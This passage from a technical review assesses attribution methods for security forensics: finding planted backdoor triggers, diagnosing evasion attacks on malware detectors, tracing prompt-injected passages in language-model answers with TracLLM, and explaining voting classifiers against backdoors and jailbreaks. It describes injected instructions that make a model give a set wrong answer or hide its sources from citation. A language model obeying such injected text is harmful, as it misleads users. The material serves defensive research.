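Casper and colleagues tested a different kind of tool, feature synthesis, for investigators who have no input containing the trigger. It constructs images that push the model's output towards a chosen class, in the hope that they will resemble the trigger. The researchers planted 12 backdoors in a ResNet-50. Four responded to a patch, four to a visual style such as jaguar fur applied to the whole image, and four to an ordinary object in the scene, such as a fork.

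The study used nine synthesis methods, two of them new, and showed the results to 1,000 people in ten groups of 100, one of which saw the output of all the methods together. For each backdoor, participants had to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With any single method, participants picked the right trigger no more than 50% of the time on average. No single method worked in general for the style triggers. The group that saw all the methods' images together had the highest average, but not by a statistically significant margin.

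The task was also easier than a real search because the list of options always included the right answer. Synthesis can produce candidates where attribution can't start, but someone still has to stamp each one on clean images and check whether the output changes.

### From planted triggers to real attacks

The triggers in the attribution tests were mostly compact and strong. Casper and colleagues' four patch triggers succeeded on 92% to 98% of images. Their ordinary-object triggers, which they consider perhaps the most realistic, succeeded on only 31% to 43%, and they didn't test the attribution methods on those. They caution that models tend to learn implanted backdoors strongly, so these may be much easier to find than real faults.

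Failure to find an obvious planted trigger is more informative than success. If the scoring was sound and a method missed a large square that reliably flips the output, there is little reason to trust it to find a fainter cause. A method that finds the square may still miss a weaker or more scattered trigger.

Diffuse triggers also make the scoring unreliable. A style that covers the whole picture has no specific location, so a faithful map might be spread evenly and scored as a failure. In a malware detector, the trigger might be a combination of ordinary values in several distant columns, which a sliding window can't group the way it groups neighbouring pixels.

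Attribution can miss even a compact trigger if parts of it are redundant. If either half of a planted square is enough to activate the backdoor, an occlusion window that covers only one half at a time gives both halves a score of zero, as in the toy detector. It is therefore worth varying the window size when a suspected trigger doesn't show up.

All of these experiments used image classifiers, most with network designs from 2015 or earlier. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar 2021 study of text classifiers by Bastings and colleagues, which found that the usefulness of an attribution method depended on the task, the shortcut and the dataset. A good score on image patches is therefore little guide to how well a method will work on the text of a phishing email or a program's behaviour log.

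## Experiments on evasion attacks and injected text

Planting a trigger requires interfering with a model's training, whereas evasion attacks and injected text change only its input. A researcher who builds one of these input attacks can compare the original and altered inputs and knows exactly what changed. An attribution for the resulting wrong output should be related to those edits, but it is less clear how closely it should match them.

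### Counting edits that push the right way

Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, explained inputs after an attack and counted how many of the edited features had a score that favoured the attacker. Let $P(x')$ be the number of edited features in the attacked input $x'$. Among those, $\text{pos}(x', y)$ have a positive score for class $y$ and $\text{neg}(x', y)$ have a negative one. With $k$ classes, the two measures for a single input are

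$$\text{precision}(x') = \frac12\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{y \ne y_{\text{true}}}\frac{\text{pos}(x', y)}{P(x')} + \frac{\text{neg}(x', y_{\text{true}})}{P(x')}\right)$$

$$\text{error}(x') = \frac{\text{pos}(x', y_{\text{true}})}{P(x')}$$

Suppose an attacker adds four libraries to a malicious program and the detector now classifies it as benign. LIME gives the additions scores of −0.30, −0.10, +0.05 and 0 for the malware class. Two of the four additions appear to help the attack, so precision is 0.5 (with two classes, both halves of the formula give the same number). One appears to hurt it, so error is 0.25. Amich and Eshete call a sample highly correlated if its precision is above 0.5. This sample doesn't qualify, even though the scores that favor the attack total 0.40 in magnitude and the one against it is only 0.05.

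The measures don't account for the size of the scores or for any feature that the attacker left alone. An attribution could put its ten highest scores on untouched features and still get a precision of 1. An explainer that gave every feature a negative malware score would get a precision of 1 on every file. An analyst needs the edited features to stand out from the rest. Testing this requires a measure of how many edited features the explanation recovers, as researchers have used for network traffic.

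The experiment covered eight models. Five classified programs from CuckooTrace, a set of 40,000 Windows programs with 1,549 on/off features that record which system functions, files and libraries each program used when it ran. The attack only added features, and it continued until the model classified the program as benign. Two models used EMBER's static file features, and the attack again only added features. The last model classified handwritten digits from MNIST, and the attack added random noise to the background. Amich and Eshete explained the malware models with LIME and the digit model with SHAP.

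| Data | Model | Accuracy after attack | High-correlation rate | Average error | Accuracy after guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuckooTrace | Small neural network | 6% | 35% | 33% | 0% |
| CuckooTrace | Logistic regression | 22% | 35% | 39% | 0% |
| CuckooTrace | Random forest | 19% | 36% | 61% | 0% |
| CuckooTrace | Decision tree | 8% | 67% | 38% | 1% |
| CuckooTrace | Extra trees | 16% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
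| EMBER | LightGBM | 56% | 95% | 7% | 27% |
| EMBER | Deep neural network | 12% | 97% | 5% | 12% |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 33% | 44% | 49% | 25% |

On average, the high-correlation rate is 55%, and 36% of the edits appear to push the wrong way. The EMBER models differ greatly from the others, and without them the averages are 42% and 46%, respectively.

The rate's definition also needs correcting. The printed formula counts only the samples that fooled the model but divides by all the attacked samples. LightGBM still classified 56% of its attacked samples correctly, so its rate couldn't exceed 44% under that definition. The reported 95% is presumably the rate among successful attacks only.

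### What a weak match can mean

The edits are the only difference between the two inputs, so together they caused the misclassification, but not every edit necessarily helped. A clumsy attacker makes many edits that do nothing or backfire, and only a few that work. A faithful explainer's attributions would then match the edits only weakly. The MNIST result is expected from a faithful explainer if the noise is random and about half of the altered pixels happen to favour the true digit. But an explainer that assigned signs at random would also give an average error near 50%, so the result can't be used to distinguish a faithful explainer from a random one.

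Edits can also interact, as the toy detector's features do. If either of two added libraries is enough to make the detector pass the file, an explanation based on single removals gives both a score of zero. The sample's precision is then 0 even though each edit would have worked alone.

The remaining possibility is that the explainer is wrong. Amich and Eshete didn't test whether LIME and SHAP were faithful on their eight models. They chose LIME because studies by Warnecke and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, the latter on Android malware, had found that it did well on other security models. They chose SHAP for the digits because it has a version designed for deep networks. Their only check was to run SHAP 100 times on one digit, where the scores varied by about 1%. This shows that SHAP was stable on that digit, but a stable explainer can still be wrong.

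A second experiment in the same paper is more informative about faithfulness, although it was designed to improve the attack. This time the attacker explained the original input first and edited only features that supported the true class. Accuracy fell on all eight models, in most cases to zero on CuckooTrace. The attack's gain was measured from the models' own outputs, so the signs of the LIME and SHAP attributions probably carried real information. However, the guided attack may have worked better because it made more edits, and ruling this out would require a comparison with a random attack that made the same number. The high-correlation rate also rose, to an average of 81%, but this result is close to circular because the same explainer was used to help choose the edits and then to evaluate them.

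The guided attack also reveals some of LIME's mistakes. In logistic regression, switching on a feature always pushes the prediction in the same direction, whatever the other features are. Yet LIME scored 6% of the guided edits as harmful to the attack after marking the same features as good targets, so one of the two explanations must be wrong in each case. Since 6% is far below the original attack's 39% error on that model, most of that 39% was probably due to wasted edits rather than LIME's mistakes.

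For the random forest, the same contradiction affected 51% of the edits. Amich and Eshete interpreted the forest's high error in the original attack as a sign of robustness to individual edits, but the forest was no harder to fool than logistic regression. Either interactions between features or a poor fit by LIME could explain the 51%, and Amich and Eshete note that LIME's linear approximation may suit forests poorly.

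Low precision can also come from scores of zero. In the guided attack on extra trees (a relative of the random forest), every sample fooled the model and the average error was only 1.2%, yet just 48% of samples counted as highly correlated. These figures are only possible if, on average, at least a quarter of the edited features scored exactly zero. LIME fits weights for a limited number of features, so an edited feature can score zero just because it wasn't among them.

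The researchers could have separated these causes by restoring each edit's original value in the attacked input and running the model again. If the malware score rises, the edit was helping the attack, and LIME should have given it a negative score for malware. If restoring the value makes no difference, alone or in combination with other edits, the edit contributed nothing to the attack.

Any mismatch with LIME's signs that remains after this comparison is an error in LIME's attribution. The logistic regression is even easier to check, because its coefficients already give the direction of each edit's effect. Restoring original values also avoids most of the off-distribution problem, as in Lin and colleagues' repair test.

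### Recognising attacks from attribution patterns

Other researchers use attributions to decide whether an input is adversarial at all. PASA, from Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, adds random noise $\eta$ to an input and measures how far the network's logits $Z$ and its Integrated Gradients scores $\phi$ move:

$$\delta_1 = \lVert Z(x+\eta) - Z(x)\rVert_1, \qquad \delta_2 = \lVert \phi(x+\eta) - \phi(x)\rVert_1$$

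The double bars mean the sum of the absolute changes. PASA learns the normal range of both numbers from harmless inputs and rejects any input that falls outside either range. It needs no attack examples to set these ranges, although Bhusal and colleagues used some to choose the amount of noise.

The results are given as AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing. PASA's average AUC across attacks ranged from 0.79 to 0.93 on six image models. On CIC-IDS2017, a network traffic dataset, its AUC was 0.97 to 0.99 depending on the attack, compared with 0.63 to 0.76 for an earlier attribution-based detector. The traffic attacks changed feature values directly, so some of the inputs may not correspond to traffic anyone could send.

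PASA does not need faithful attributions to detect attacks. Suppose a bug assigns every score to the wrong feature, always in the same way. If noise changes the correct scores from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the absolute changes add up to 0.8. The bug would reorder these scores to (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), and the changes would still add up to 0.8. PASA would therefore catch the same attacks, even though every score in its explanations would be attached to the wrong feature.

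Part of the signal may come from the model's output rather than the explanation. For a single-layer network, Bhusal and colleagues derive that the shift in Integrated Gradients is proportional to the shift in the model's output, so $\delta_2$ partly measures the same thing as $\delta_1$. How much the attributions add depends on the model. On one CIFAR-10 network, the logits alone did better than the attributions alone. On another, the attributions alone did nearly as well as both together, and on ImageNet the combination clearly beat either.

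PASA also detects some attacks poorly. Its AUC on a CIFAR-10 network fell from 0.98 to 0.69 against an attacker who knew how it worked and shaped both the logits and the attributions to look normal. It scored 0.59 on one test of attacks that keep the total change to the image very small, and the PASA paper says that the method doesn't work directly on adversarial patches.

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, built a detector that is even less able to identify which feature an attack changed, because it uses SHAP values for the neurons in the network's second-to-last layer, not for the pixels. On CIFAR-10, 64 neurons and ten classes gave 640 SHAP values per image, and they trained a second network to tell normal images from adversarial ones using these values. Its AUC was about 0.97 on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, including for kinds of attack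 left out of the training. They didn't test it against an attacker who knew about the detector.

Each logit is a weighted sum of those neurons' activations, so if SHAP explains a logit, a neuron's score is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation. A detector given the raw activations would have had much the same information. Fidel and colleagues don't report a comparison with one. Their result is good evidence that adversarial images leave traces inside a network, but it doesn't show that an analyst can use SHAP to work out what the attacker changed.

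### Tracing an answer to injected text

When a language model answers from a long document or a set of search results, the features can be whole passages. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for finding which passages produced a suspicious answer. Its value function for a set of passages is the probability that the model generates that answer when given only those passages.

Computing Shapley values for hundreds of passages takes too long, so TracLLM searches by groups. To find the top five of 200 passages, it makes eight groups of 25, scores each group, keeps the five with the highest scores and splits each in half. It repeats the scoring, selection and splitting until each group is a single passage.

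TracLLM also changes the Shapley value, averaging only the largest 20% of the increases a passage makes to the answer's probability. A passage that supplies half of an argument raises that probability only if the other half is already there, and averaging over all orderings would dilute this effect. Each passage (or group) then gets the highest of three scores: this modified Shapley value, the effect of removing it, and the effect of showing it to the model alone. The scores no longer add up to the model's output, so they are good for finding passages that influenced the answer but don't measure shares of responsibility.

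In the main test, Wang and colleagues inserted an instruction to give a specific wrong answer at five random places in a long document, then cut the document into 100-word passages. Each method named five passages. Precision is the share of those that contained injected text, and recall is the share of all injected passages that the method found. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. These are the results for MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs:

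| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.04 | 9 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2 |
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| Shapley values (5 random orderings) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| LIME | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 |
| Showing the model one passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |

Removing one passage at a time fails for the same reason as in the toy detector. Four other copies of the instruction remain, so the answer doesn't change. Showing the model each passage alone avoids this problem, and it matched TracLLM in a hundredth of the time. With 20 orderings, ordinary Shapley values also matched TracLLM (0.95 and 0.78), but computing them took over half an hour per answer.

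TracLLM's recall is better than it looks. An instruction can span two passages, and the figures imply about six injected passages per document, so a method that is allowed to name only five can't achieve recall much above 0.8.

TracLLM is worth its running time when injected texts work together. In one test, the attacker injected one text that stated Bob's favourite phrase and another that told the model to output it. With GPT-4o-mini, showing the model one passage at a time found 14% of the injected passages, while TracLLM found 95%. TracLLM also did better with a single injected instruction, with a recall of 0.93 against 0.84.

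As with planted triggers, the model may not have used everything the attacker inserted. Wang and colleagues therefore also deleted the five named passages and asked the question again. With three injected instructions, the attack's success rate fell from 77% to 3% on MuSiQue and from 96% to 2% on a set of long stories. With false documents planted in a search database, it fell from 50% to 7% on one set of questions, where the model gave the attacker's answer 5% of the time even without an attack. This is the paper's most useful result for an investigator because it shows that the deleted set contained what the attack depended on. It doesn't show whether each passage in the set contributed, and with three injections, a list of five usually includes some that played no part in the attack.

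Wang and colleagues also prove that, for two kinds of answers, the search can't miss a responsible passage if the investigator asks for at least as many passages as there are responsible ones. The first kind appears exactly when all of a certain set of passages are present, and the second appears exactly when at least one of the set is. In both cases, the search keeps every group that contains a responsible passage because such a group has a positive Shapley value, while a group without one never changes the answer and has a value of exactly zero.

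The proof doesn't cover mixed cases. Suppose passage A is enough alone to produce the answer, while B and C work only together. If the first split puts A and B in one group and C in another, C never makes a difference, because it isn't enough without the first group, and with that group the model already gives the answer. The search can therefore drop C, then find no effect for B either, and return only A. After the investigator deletes A, the model still gives the same answer because B and C remain. The proof also assumes exact Shapley values, whereas the tool estimates them and combines them with other scores.

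When an attack contains more injections than the tool can list in one run, Wang and colleagues delete the listed passages, ask the model again, and rerun the search for as long as the same answer comes back. With ten injected instructions, this took about two runs on average and reduced the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%.

Asking a model for its own citations takes much less computation, and it worked better with GPT-4o, a stronger model from 2024. On planted false documents, it beat TracLLM on one of three question sets, with a precision of 0.88 against 0.80. But when the attacker added "Do not cite this passage" to each document, its precision fell to 0.55. The model under investigation writes the citations, so the injected text can influence them too.

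### A guarantee for voting classifiers

Some defences classify a text by voting. They show a base model many random subsets of the words, and the label with the most votes wins. An attacker who changes a few words can affect only the subsets that contain them. If the attack succeeds anyway, the votes also offer a cheap way to find the changed words, as Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, show. For a text of $d$ words, subsets $z$ of $k$ words and a winning label $\hat y$, word $i$ gets

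$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d}\,\Pr\bigl(h(z) = \hat y \mid i \in z\bigr)$$

where $h(z)$ is the base model's vote. In other words, a word scores highly if subsets that contain it tend to vote for the winner. The votes already exist, so the explanation adds about 0.03 seconds.

Suppose a classifier votes over every three-word subset of a four-word text, and one trigger word always produces the attacker's label. Three of the four subsets contain the trigger, so the attacker's label wins with 75% of the votes. The trigger's score is 1/4. Every other word is in three subsets, two of which contain the trigger, so each gets 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6. The scores add up to 0.75, the winning label's share of the votes. Wang and Jia prove that the scores always add up to this share, and that they rank words in the same order as Shapley values for the voting classifier. But words that have no effect on the label still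 get credit, so only the ranking is informative.

The paper's security guarantee covers attacks that change the verdict while keeping the attacker's words out of the explanation. If an attacker changes at most $T$ words and flips the verdict, a theorem gives a minimum number of changed words that must appear among the top-scored words. Flipping the verdict requires many subsets to switch their votes to the new label, and only subsets containing a changed word can switch. Those switched votes raise the changed words' scores. The minimum is higher when the original vote was decisive and when the explanation lists more words, and the guaranteed share falls as the attacker changes more words.

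The formula uses the votes on the original text, so an investigator who has only the attacked version can't calculate this number. A defender can calculate it in advance for known inputs. The theorem also covers only classifiers that vote in this way.

Wang and Jia compared EnsembleSHAP with Shapley values and LIME, using BERT, a 2018 language model, as the voter. On film reviews with a backdoor trigger, EnsembleSHAP's top five words included 89% of the trigger words, against 49% for Shapley values. Deleting the 10% of words that EnsembleSHAP scored highest changed the label in 81% of cases, against 52% for Shapley values and 12% for LIME. When the attacker had instead replaced words to fool the classifier, the same deletion test changed the label in 98% of cases for EnsembleSHAP, 85% for Shapley values and 28% for LIME.

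The comparison is uneven because Shapley values and LIME explained the base model's prediction on the whole text, while the deletion test measured the voting classifier. Explaining the vote with 1,000 altered texts and 1,000 votes on each would take a million runs of the base model. The results are a good reason to use EnsembleSHAP on a voting classifier, since it needs less compute and explains the vote, but they don't show that LIME is unfaithful to the base model.

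The advantage was smaller on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model past its safety training. The classifier votes on whether a prompt is harmful, and the explanation should identify the harmful request inside it. With Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, 66% of EnsembleSHAP's top ten words belonged to the request when the jailbreak was a string of optimised characters, compared with 65% for LIME. For two kinds of jailbreak written in ordinary prose, the figures were 43% and 38% for EnsembleSHAP and 34% and 33% for LIME.

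## Comparisons of methods on malware and vulnerability detectors

In ordinary malware analysis, nobody has planted a trigger or recorded the attacker's edits, so researchers have no known answer to check an attribution against. Instead, they have run several methods on the same detector and compared the results with one another.

### Measuring disagreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared mostly about the top features, usually the first five to ten, and about the signs and order of the scores. All but one thought the sizes of the scores were not comparable between methods.

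Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. Let $T_a$ and $T_b$ be the $k$ features with the largest scores in two explanations, ignoring signs. Then

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}$$

which is the top-k overlap. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, and sign agreement only if it has the same sign. Signed rank agreement requires both. Here is an invented example for an Android app:

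| Permission | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| SEND_SMS | +0.40 (1st) | +0.15 (3rd) |
| READ_SMS | +0.25 (2nd) | −0.20 (2nd) |
| INTERNET | −0.15 (3rd) | −0.35 (1st) |
| READ_CONTACTS | +0.10 (4th) | +0.05 (5th) |
| CAMERA | +0.05 (5th) | +0.10 (4th) |

With $k = 3$, both lists contain the same three permissions, so feature agreement is 1. Only READ_SMS keeps its position, so rank agreement is 1/3. SEND_SMS and INTERNET keep their signs, so sign agreement is 2/3. No permission keeps both its position and its sign, so signed rank agreement is 0. A study could therefore report perfect agreement or none for this pair, depending on the metric.

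Two more measures compare the order of any features the user selects. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in both lists. For the whole table, it is 6 out of 10. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, is 0.5.

### Disagreement on everyday data

Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. They used four datasets covering criminal defendants (COMPAS), loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

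- For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants.
- On news articles, with $k = 11$, rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs.
- On photographs divided into regions, LIME and KernelSHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a signed rank agreement of 0.82. When the features were single pixels, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

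Some of these measures need a reference point. COMPAS has only seven features, and any two sets of five share at least three, so feature agreement at $k = 5$ can't fall below 0.6. Rank agreement, by contrast, can be low even when two rankings are similar. If two rankings are identical except that the top feature in one is last in the other, no feature has the same position in both, and rank agreement is zero.

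Random variation explains little of the disagreement, because the researchers generally increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much. For COMPAS, they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 combinations of features. On tabular data, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two groups disagreed with each other. Much of the disagreement is probably because the methods correctly measure different things. On a linear model with a zero baseline, the first group gives a feature's weight, and the second gives the weight times the feature's value.

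The researchers then showed each participant five pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on. (The paper reports 24 participants in its introduction and 25 in its results.) When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient × input 7%. Their main reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33%), a match with intuition (32%), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). None of these reasons is evidence about what the model relied on, and choosing by intuition favors explanations that seem plausible.

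Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses about everyday work relied on arbitrary heuristics or described no way to resolve disagreements. That is 12 of the only 14 participants who had met such disagreements at work. Seven of the 12 had a personal rule and five had no answer. The other two participants suggested using a metric such as fidelity.

### Six methods on four security detectors

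Warnecke and colleagues made a similar comparison on four neural networks used for security:

- Drebin+ detects malicious Android apps from their permissions, function calls and other static features.
- Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files from 135 features, such as the number of fonts or scripts.
- DAMD detects malicious Android apps from their bytecode, a sequence of up to about 520,000 instructions.
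- VulDeePecker is the vulnerability detector that flagged the `memmove` excerpt.

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP used the networks' internals, while LIME, KernelSHAP and LEMNA only queried the networks. LEMNA, a 2018 method designed for security, fits a weighted mixture of linear models instead of a single one.

The study compared the methods on six criteria: how far the model's score falls when top features are removed, how few features get large attribution scores, whether every input gets a usable explanation, stability, speed, and resistance to manipulation. For resistance to manipulation, the researchers relied on published attacks and ran no experiments of their own.

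The methods' top-10 feature lists differed considerably, and on VulDeePecker every method produced a different set. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for each detector, where lower is better. The last column is the average overlap between the top features in three runs on the same input.

| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Average area | Repeat-run overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
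| Integrated Gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 0.431 | 1.000 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.454 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.582 | 0.353 |
| Plain gradients | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.600 | 1.000 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.702 | 0.289 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.279 |

Integrated Gradients and LRP did best overall, and Warnecke and colleagues recommend them to anyone with access to the network. They recommend LIME to everyone else. KernelSHAP, the favourite of Krishna and colleagues' participants, had the worst average.

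Sampling probably accounts for some of the poor results. On DAMD, repeated runs shared 4% of their top 50 features for LIME, 1.6% for LEMNA and 0.7% for KernelSHAP. LIME and LEMNA used 500 altered inputs per explanation, too few to determine separate weights for hundreds of thousands of instructions. By comparison, Krishna and colleagues used 3,000 for LIME on data with at most 20 features. But the number of features can't be the only cause, because LIME's overlap was only 44.6% on Mimicus+, which has 135 features.

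This noise also lowers the overlap between different methods. The study's low top-10 overlaps are therefore partly due to running the sampling methods with too few samples, and an analyst could reduce the noise by using more.

### Determinism is not faithfulness

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP have a repeat-run overlap of 1 because they do the same calculation every time. This does not show that their attributions are faithful, since a program that always listed the features in alphabetical order would also score 1.

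On VulDeePecker, the plain gradient gave the same attributions on every run but had a deletion area of 0.856 (lower is better). LIME's area was 0.571, although its lists from repeated runs shared fewer than half of their top features. An analyst can reduce LIME's noise by averaging several runs, but rerunning a deterministic method doesn't reduce its errors.

### The effect of setting features to zero

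The deletion test may have favoured methods whose baseline matches the way the test removes features. Warnecke and colleagues set removed features to zero for Drebin+ and Mimicus+, replaced tokens with zero vectors for VulDeePecker, and replaced instructions with no-ops for DAMD.

Suppose a PDF detector adds 0.05 to its score for every page and 0.2 for every script. A file with ten pages and two scripts scores 0.9. With a baseline of no pages and no scripts, Integrated Gradients attributes 0.5 to the pages and 0.4 to the scripts. If the baseline is instead a typical harmless file with nine pages and no scripts, it attributes 0.05 to the pages and 0.4 to the scripts.

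Setting the PDF's page count to zero lowers the detector's score to 0.4, while setting its script count to zero lowers it only to 0.5, so the explanation that ranks pages first does better on the test. If the tester instead uses the typical file's values, changing the page count leaves a score of 0.85 and changing the script count leaves 0.5, so the explanation that ranks scripts first does better. That explanation is also more useful to an analyst, since a PDF with no pages isn't a realistic alternative.

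The paper gives a vector of zeros as an example baseline for Integrated Gradients. If the experiments used it, the method had this advantage on at least three detectors. The matching zeros may have helped Integrated Gradients, but they can't explain the whole ranking, because LIME and KernelSHAP also created their altered inputs by setting features to zero, and KernelSHAP still came last.

### Empty explanations for harmless apps

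For one harmless Android app, plain gradients gave high scores to the touchscreen, the launcher and internet access, while SHAP gave every feature a score of zero. Warnecke and colleagues call a method incomplete if it can fail like this. Their term is unrelated to completeness in the impossibility theorem.

The sampling methods learn from altered versions of an input, so they learn little if the classification never changes. Removing features often makes malware look harmless but rarely makes a harmless app look malicious. Warnecke and colleagues therefore counted the inputs for which at least 5% of the altered versions switched class, a level they found was sometimes enough for a usable explanation. For Drebin+, 97.1% of malicious apps met this threshold, but only 24.2% of harmless ones did. For DAMD, the figures were 94.8% and 5.9%. The paper's text gives somewhat different percentages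 for harmless apps, but the gap is large in all the reported figures.

An empty explanation can be correct when the method divides up the difference in score between an app and a baseline app with no features. If the detector classifies both as harmless, that difference may be almost zero. The features listed by the gradient are then those where tiny changes affect the score, and they aren't necessarily the reason for the verdict.

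Malware that the detector has classified as harmless is the difficult case for attack diagnosis. The code the attacker added may well have caused the verdict. But randomly removing features often deletes the malicious ones along with the additions, so the verdict stays "harmless" and the explanation may be empty. Removing only the suspected additions avoids this problem.

### Five methods on Android malware

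Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, compared LIME, SHAP and LEMNA with Anchor and LORE, which return if-then rules instead of scores. They trained classifiers on five collections of Android malware, using 295 features, and applied the explanation methods to the random forests. Some forests separated malware from harmless apps, and others identified the malware family.

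In one app that the classifier labelled as malware, LIME gave the permission READ_SMS +0.011 and SHAP gave it −0.085. Fan and colleagues present this as a conflict that leaves the analyst unsure which method to trust. But both signs could be right if the app doesn't request the permission, though the published example doesn't show whether it does. Suppose requesting READ_SMS raises the malware score by 0.2 and 40% of apps request it. A linear model's coefficient for the permission is then +0.2. For an app without it, the SHAP value is $0.2 \times (0 - 0.4) = -0.08$, because the app scores lower than it would with an average value. Switching the permission in the app's feature list and rerunning the classifier would show which way the score moves.

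Across all pairs of methods, the average similarity between explanations was below 0.3 on every dataset. Fan and colleagues measured similarity with the Dice coefficient, $2|A \cap B| / (|A| + |B|)$, for feature sets $A$ and $B$. Its maximum is lower when the sets differ in size. A three-feature rule from LORE can score at most 0.26 against LIME's top 20 features, even if all three are among them. Similarity was still below 0.3 at $k = 5$, where the lists are much closer in length, so length explains only part of the disagreement.

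Fan and colleagues then gave each method three scores:

| Method | Stability | Robustness | Effectiveness rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | About 0.85 | 0.611 | 1 |
| SHAP | About 0.85 | 0.354 | 4 |
| Anchor | Below 0.6 | 0.271 | 3 |
| LORE | Below 0.6 | 0.154 | 2 |
| LEMNA | Below 0.4 on average | 0.144 | 5 |

They measure stability as the similarity between explanations of the same app from four nearly identical forests, with 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees. This measure therefore includes the effects of small differences between models as well as random variation between runs. LIME still scored far higher than in Warnecke and colleagues' repeat runs. The detectors and settings differ, so LIME's instability in that study isn't a fixed property of the method.

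Robustness is the average similarity between explanations within a malware family minus the similarity to explanations from other families. The figures above are for one of the five collections, with $k = 5$. LIME's explanations had a similarity of 0.840 within families and 0.229 across them. High robustness is a reasonable goal if the forest uses the same evidence for a whole family. But if the forest recognises two members by different features, a faithful method should explain them differently, which will lower its robustness score.

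Effectiveness, the measure closest to faithfulness, is how often the verdict changes when the values of the top $k$ features are changed. The table gives the ranking for malware detection. On one collection, changing LIME's top five features altered 71% of the verdicts. However, the test can also switch on a feature that the app doesn't have. Adding a suspicious permission to a harmless app might change its verdict even if the permission's absence wasn't the main reason for the original verdict. Anchor and LORE are also at a disadvantage when $k$ is large, because their short rules contain fewer features to change.

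Among the methods that don't need a network's internals, LIME had the best removal results in both 2020 studies. This is a fair reason to try LIME first on a detector that an analyst can only query, but less of a reason to trust any one list of features it produces, because LIME fits its scores to altered inputs much like those used in the tests.

### Newer security studies

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly examined narrower questions. For example, *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* focuses on SHAP and uses accurate malware detectors, so that changes in the scores can't be due to a poor classifier.

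Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, built a detector that produces its own explanations. Their system, XSEC, averaged 97.33% accuracy on five tasks, including PDF and Windows malware. During training, it learns masks that each select a group of features, and a prototype, or typical pattern, to go with each mask. It classifies a file by how closely the selected features match the prototypes. The explanation is

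$$w = \sum_{i \in I} s_i\, m_i$$

where $I$ contains the best-matching prototypes for the predicted class, $s_i$ is the strength of each match, and $m_i$ is the mask, with 1 for selected features and 0 for the rest.

Shreekumar and colleagues report 100% stability, which follows from the design because the calculation has no random steps. A feature that every mask excludes can't affect the verdict, because the classifier never receives it. However, the network may have learned to ignore a feature that a mask includes, and the formula would still give that feature the mask's full weight. Two features that appear in exactly the same masks always get the same score. Since no score is negative, the scores also can't show harmless padding that lowers the malware score as evidence against the verdict.

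*Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) compares LIME, SHAP and gradients on an XGBoost classifier that looks for malicious changes to chip circuits. All three methods produced an explanation for each of 11,392 test samples. Gradients took 0.16 milliseconds per sample, SHAP 1.10 and LIME 24.4. The speed of gradients is not much of an advantage here, because XGBoost's output changes in jumps, and a gradient estimated from small changes to the input is zero unless one of those changes crosses a jump.

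The classifier's 99.33% accuracy is also weak evidence that it can detect trojans. Only 72 of the samples contained a trojan, so a program that never reported one would be 99.37% accurate. Before relying on explanations of the classifier's predictions, an analyst would want to know how many of the 72 it caught.

Some newer work on vulnerability detectors examines whether the detector relies on the right code, rather than whether the attributions are faithful. *UntrustVul* (2025) automatically identifies alerts that point to lines unrelated to the vulnerability, and explicitly aims at plausibility. *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (2025) sorts code features into genuine and spurious ones to measure how each kind affects a detector. Both could help a team reject a bad detector, but a check on highlighted lines depends on the highlighting being faithful. Unfaithful highlighting can make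 a sound alert look untrustworthy.

### What agreement between methods can show

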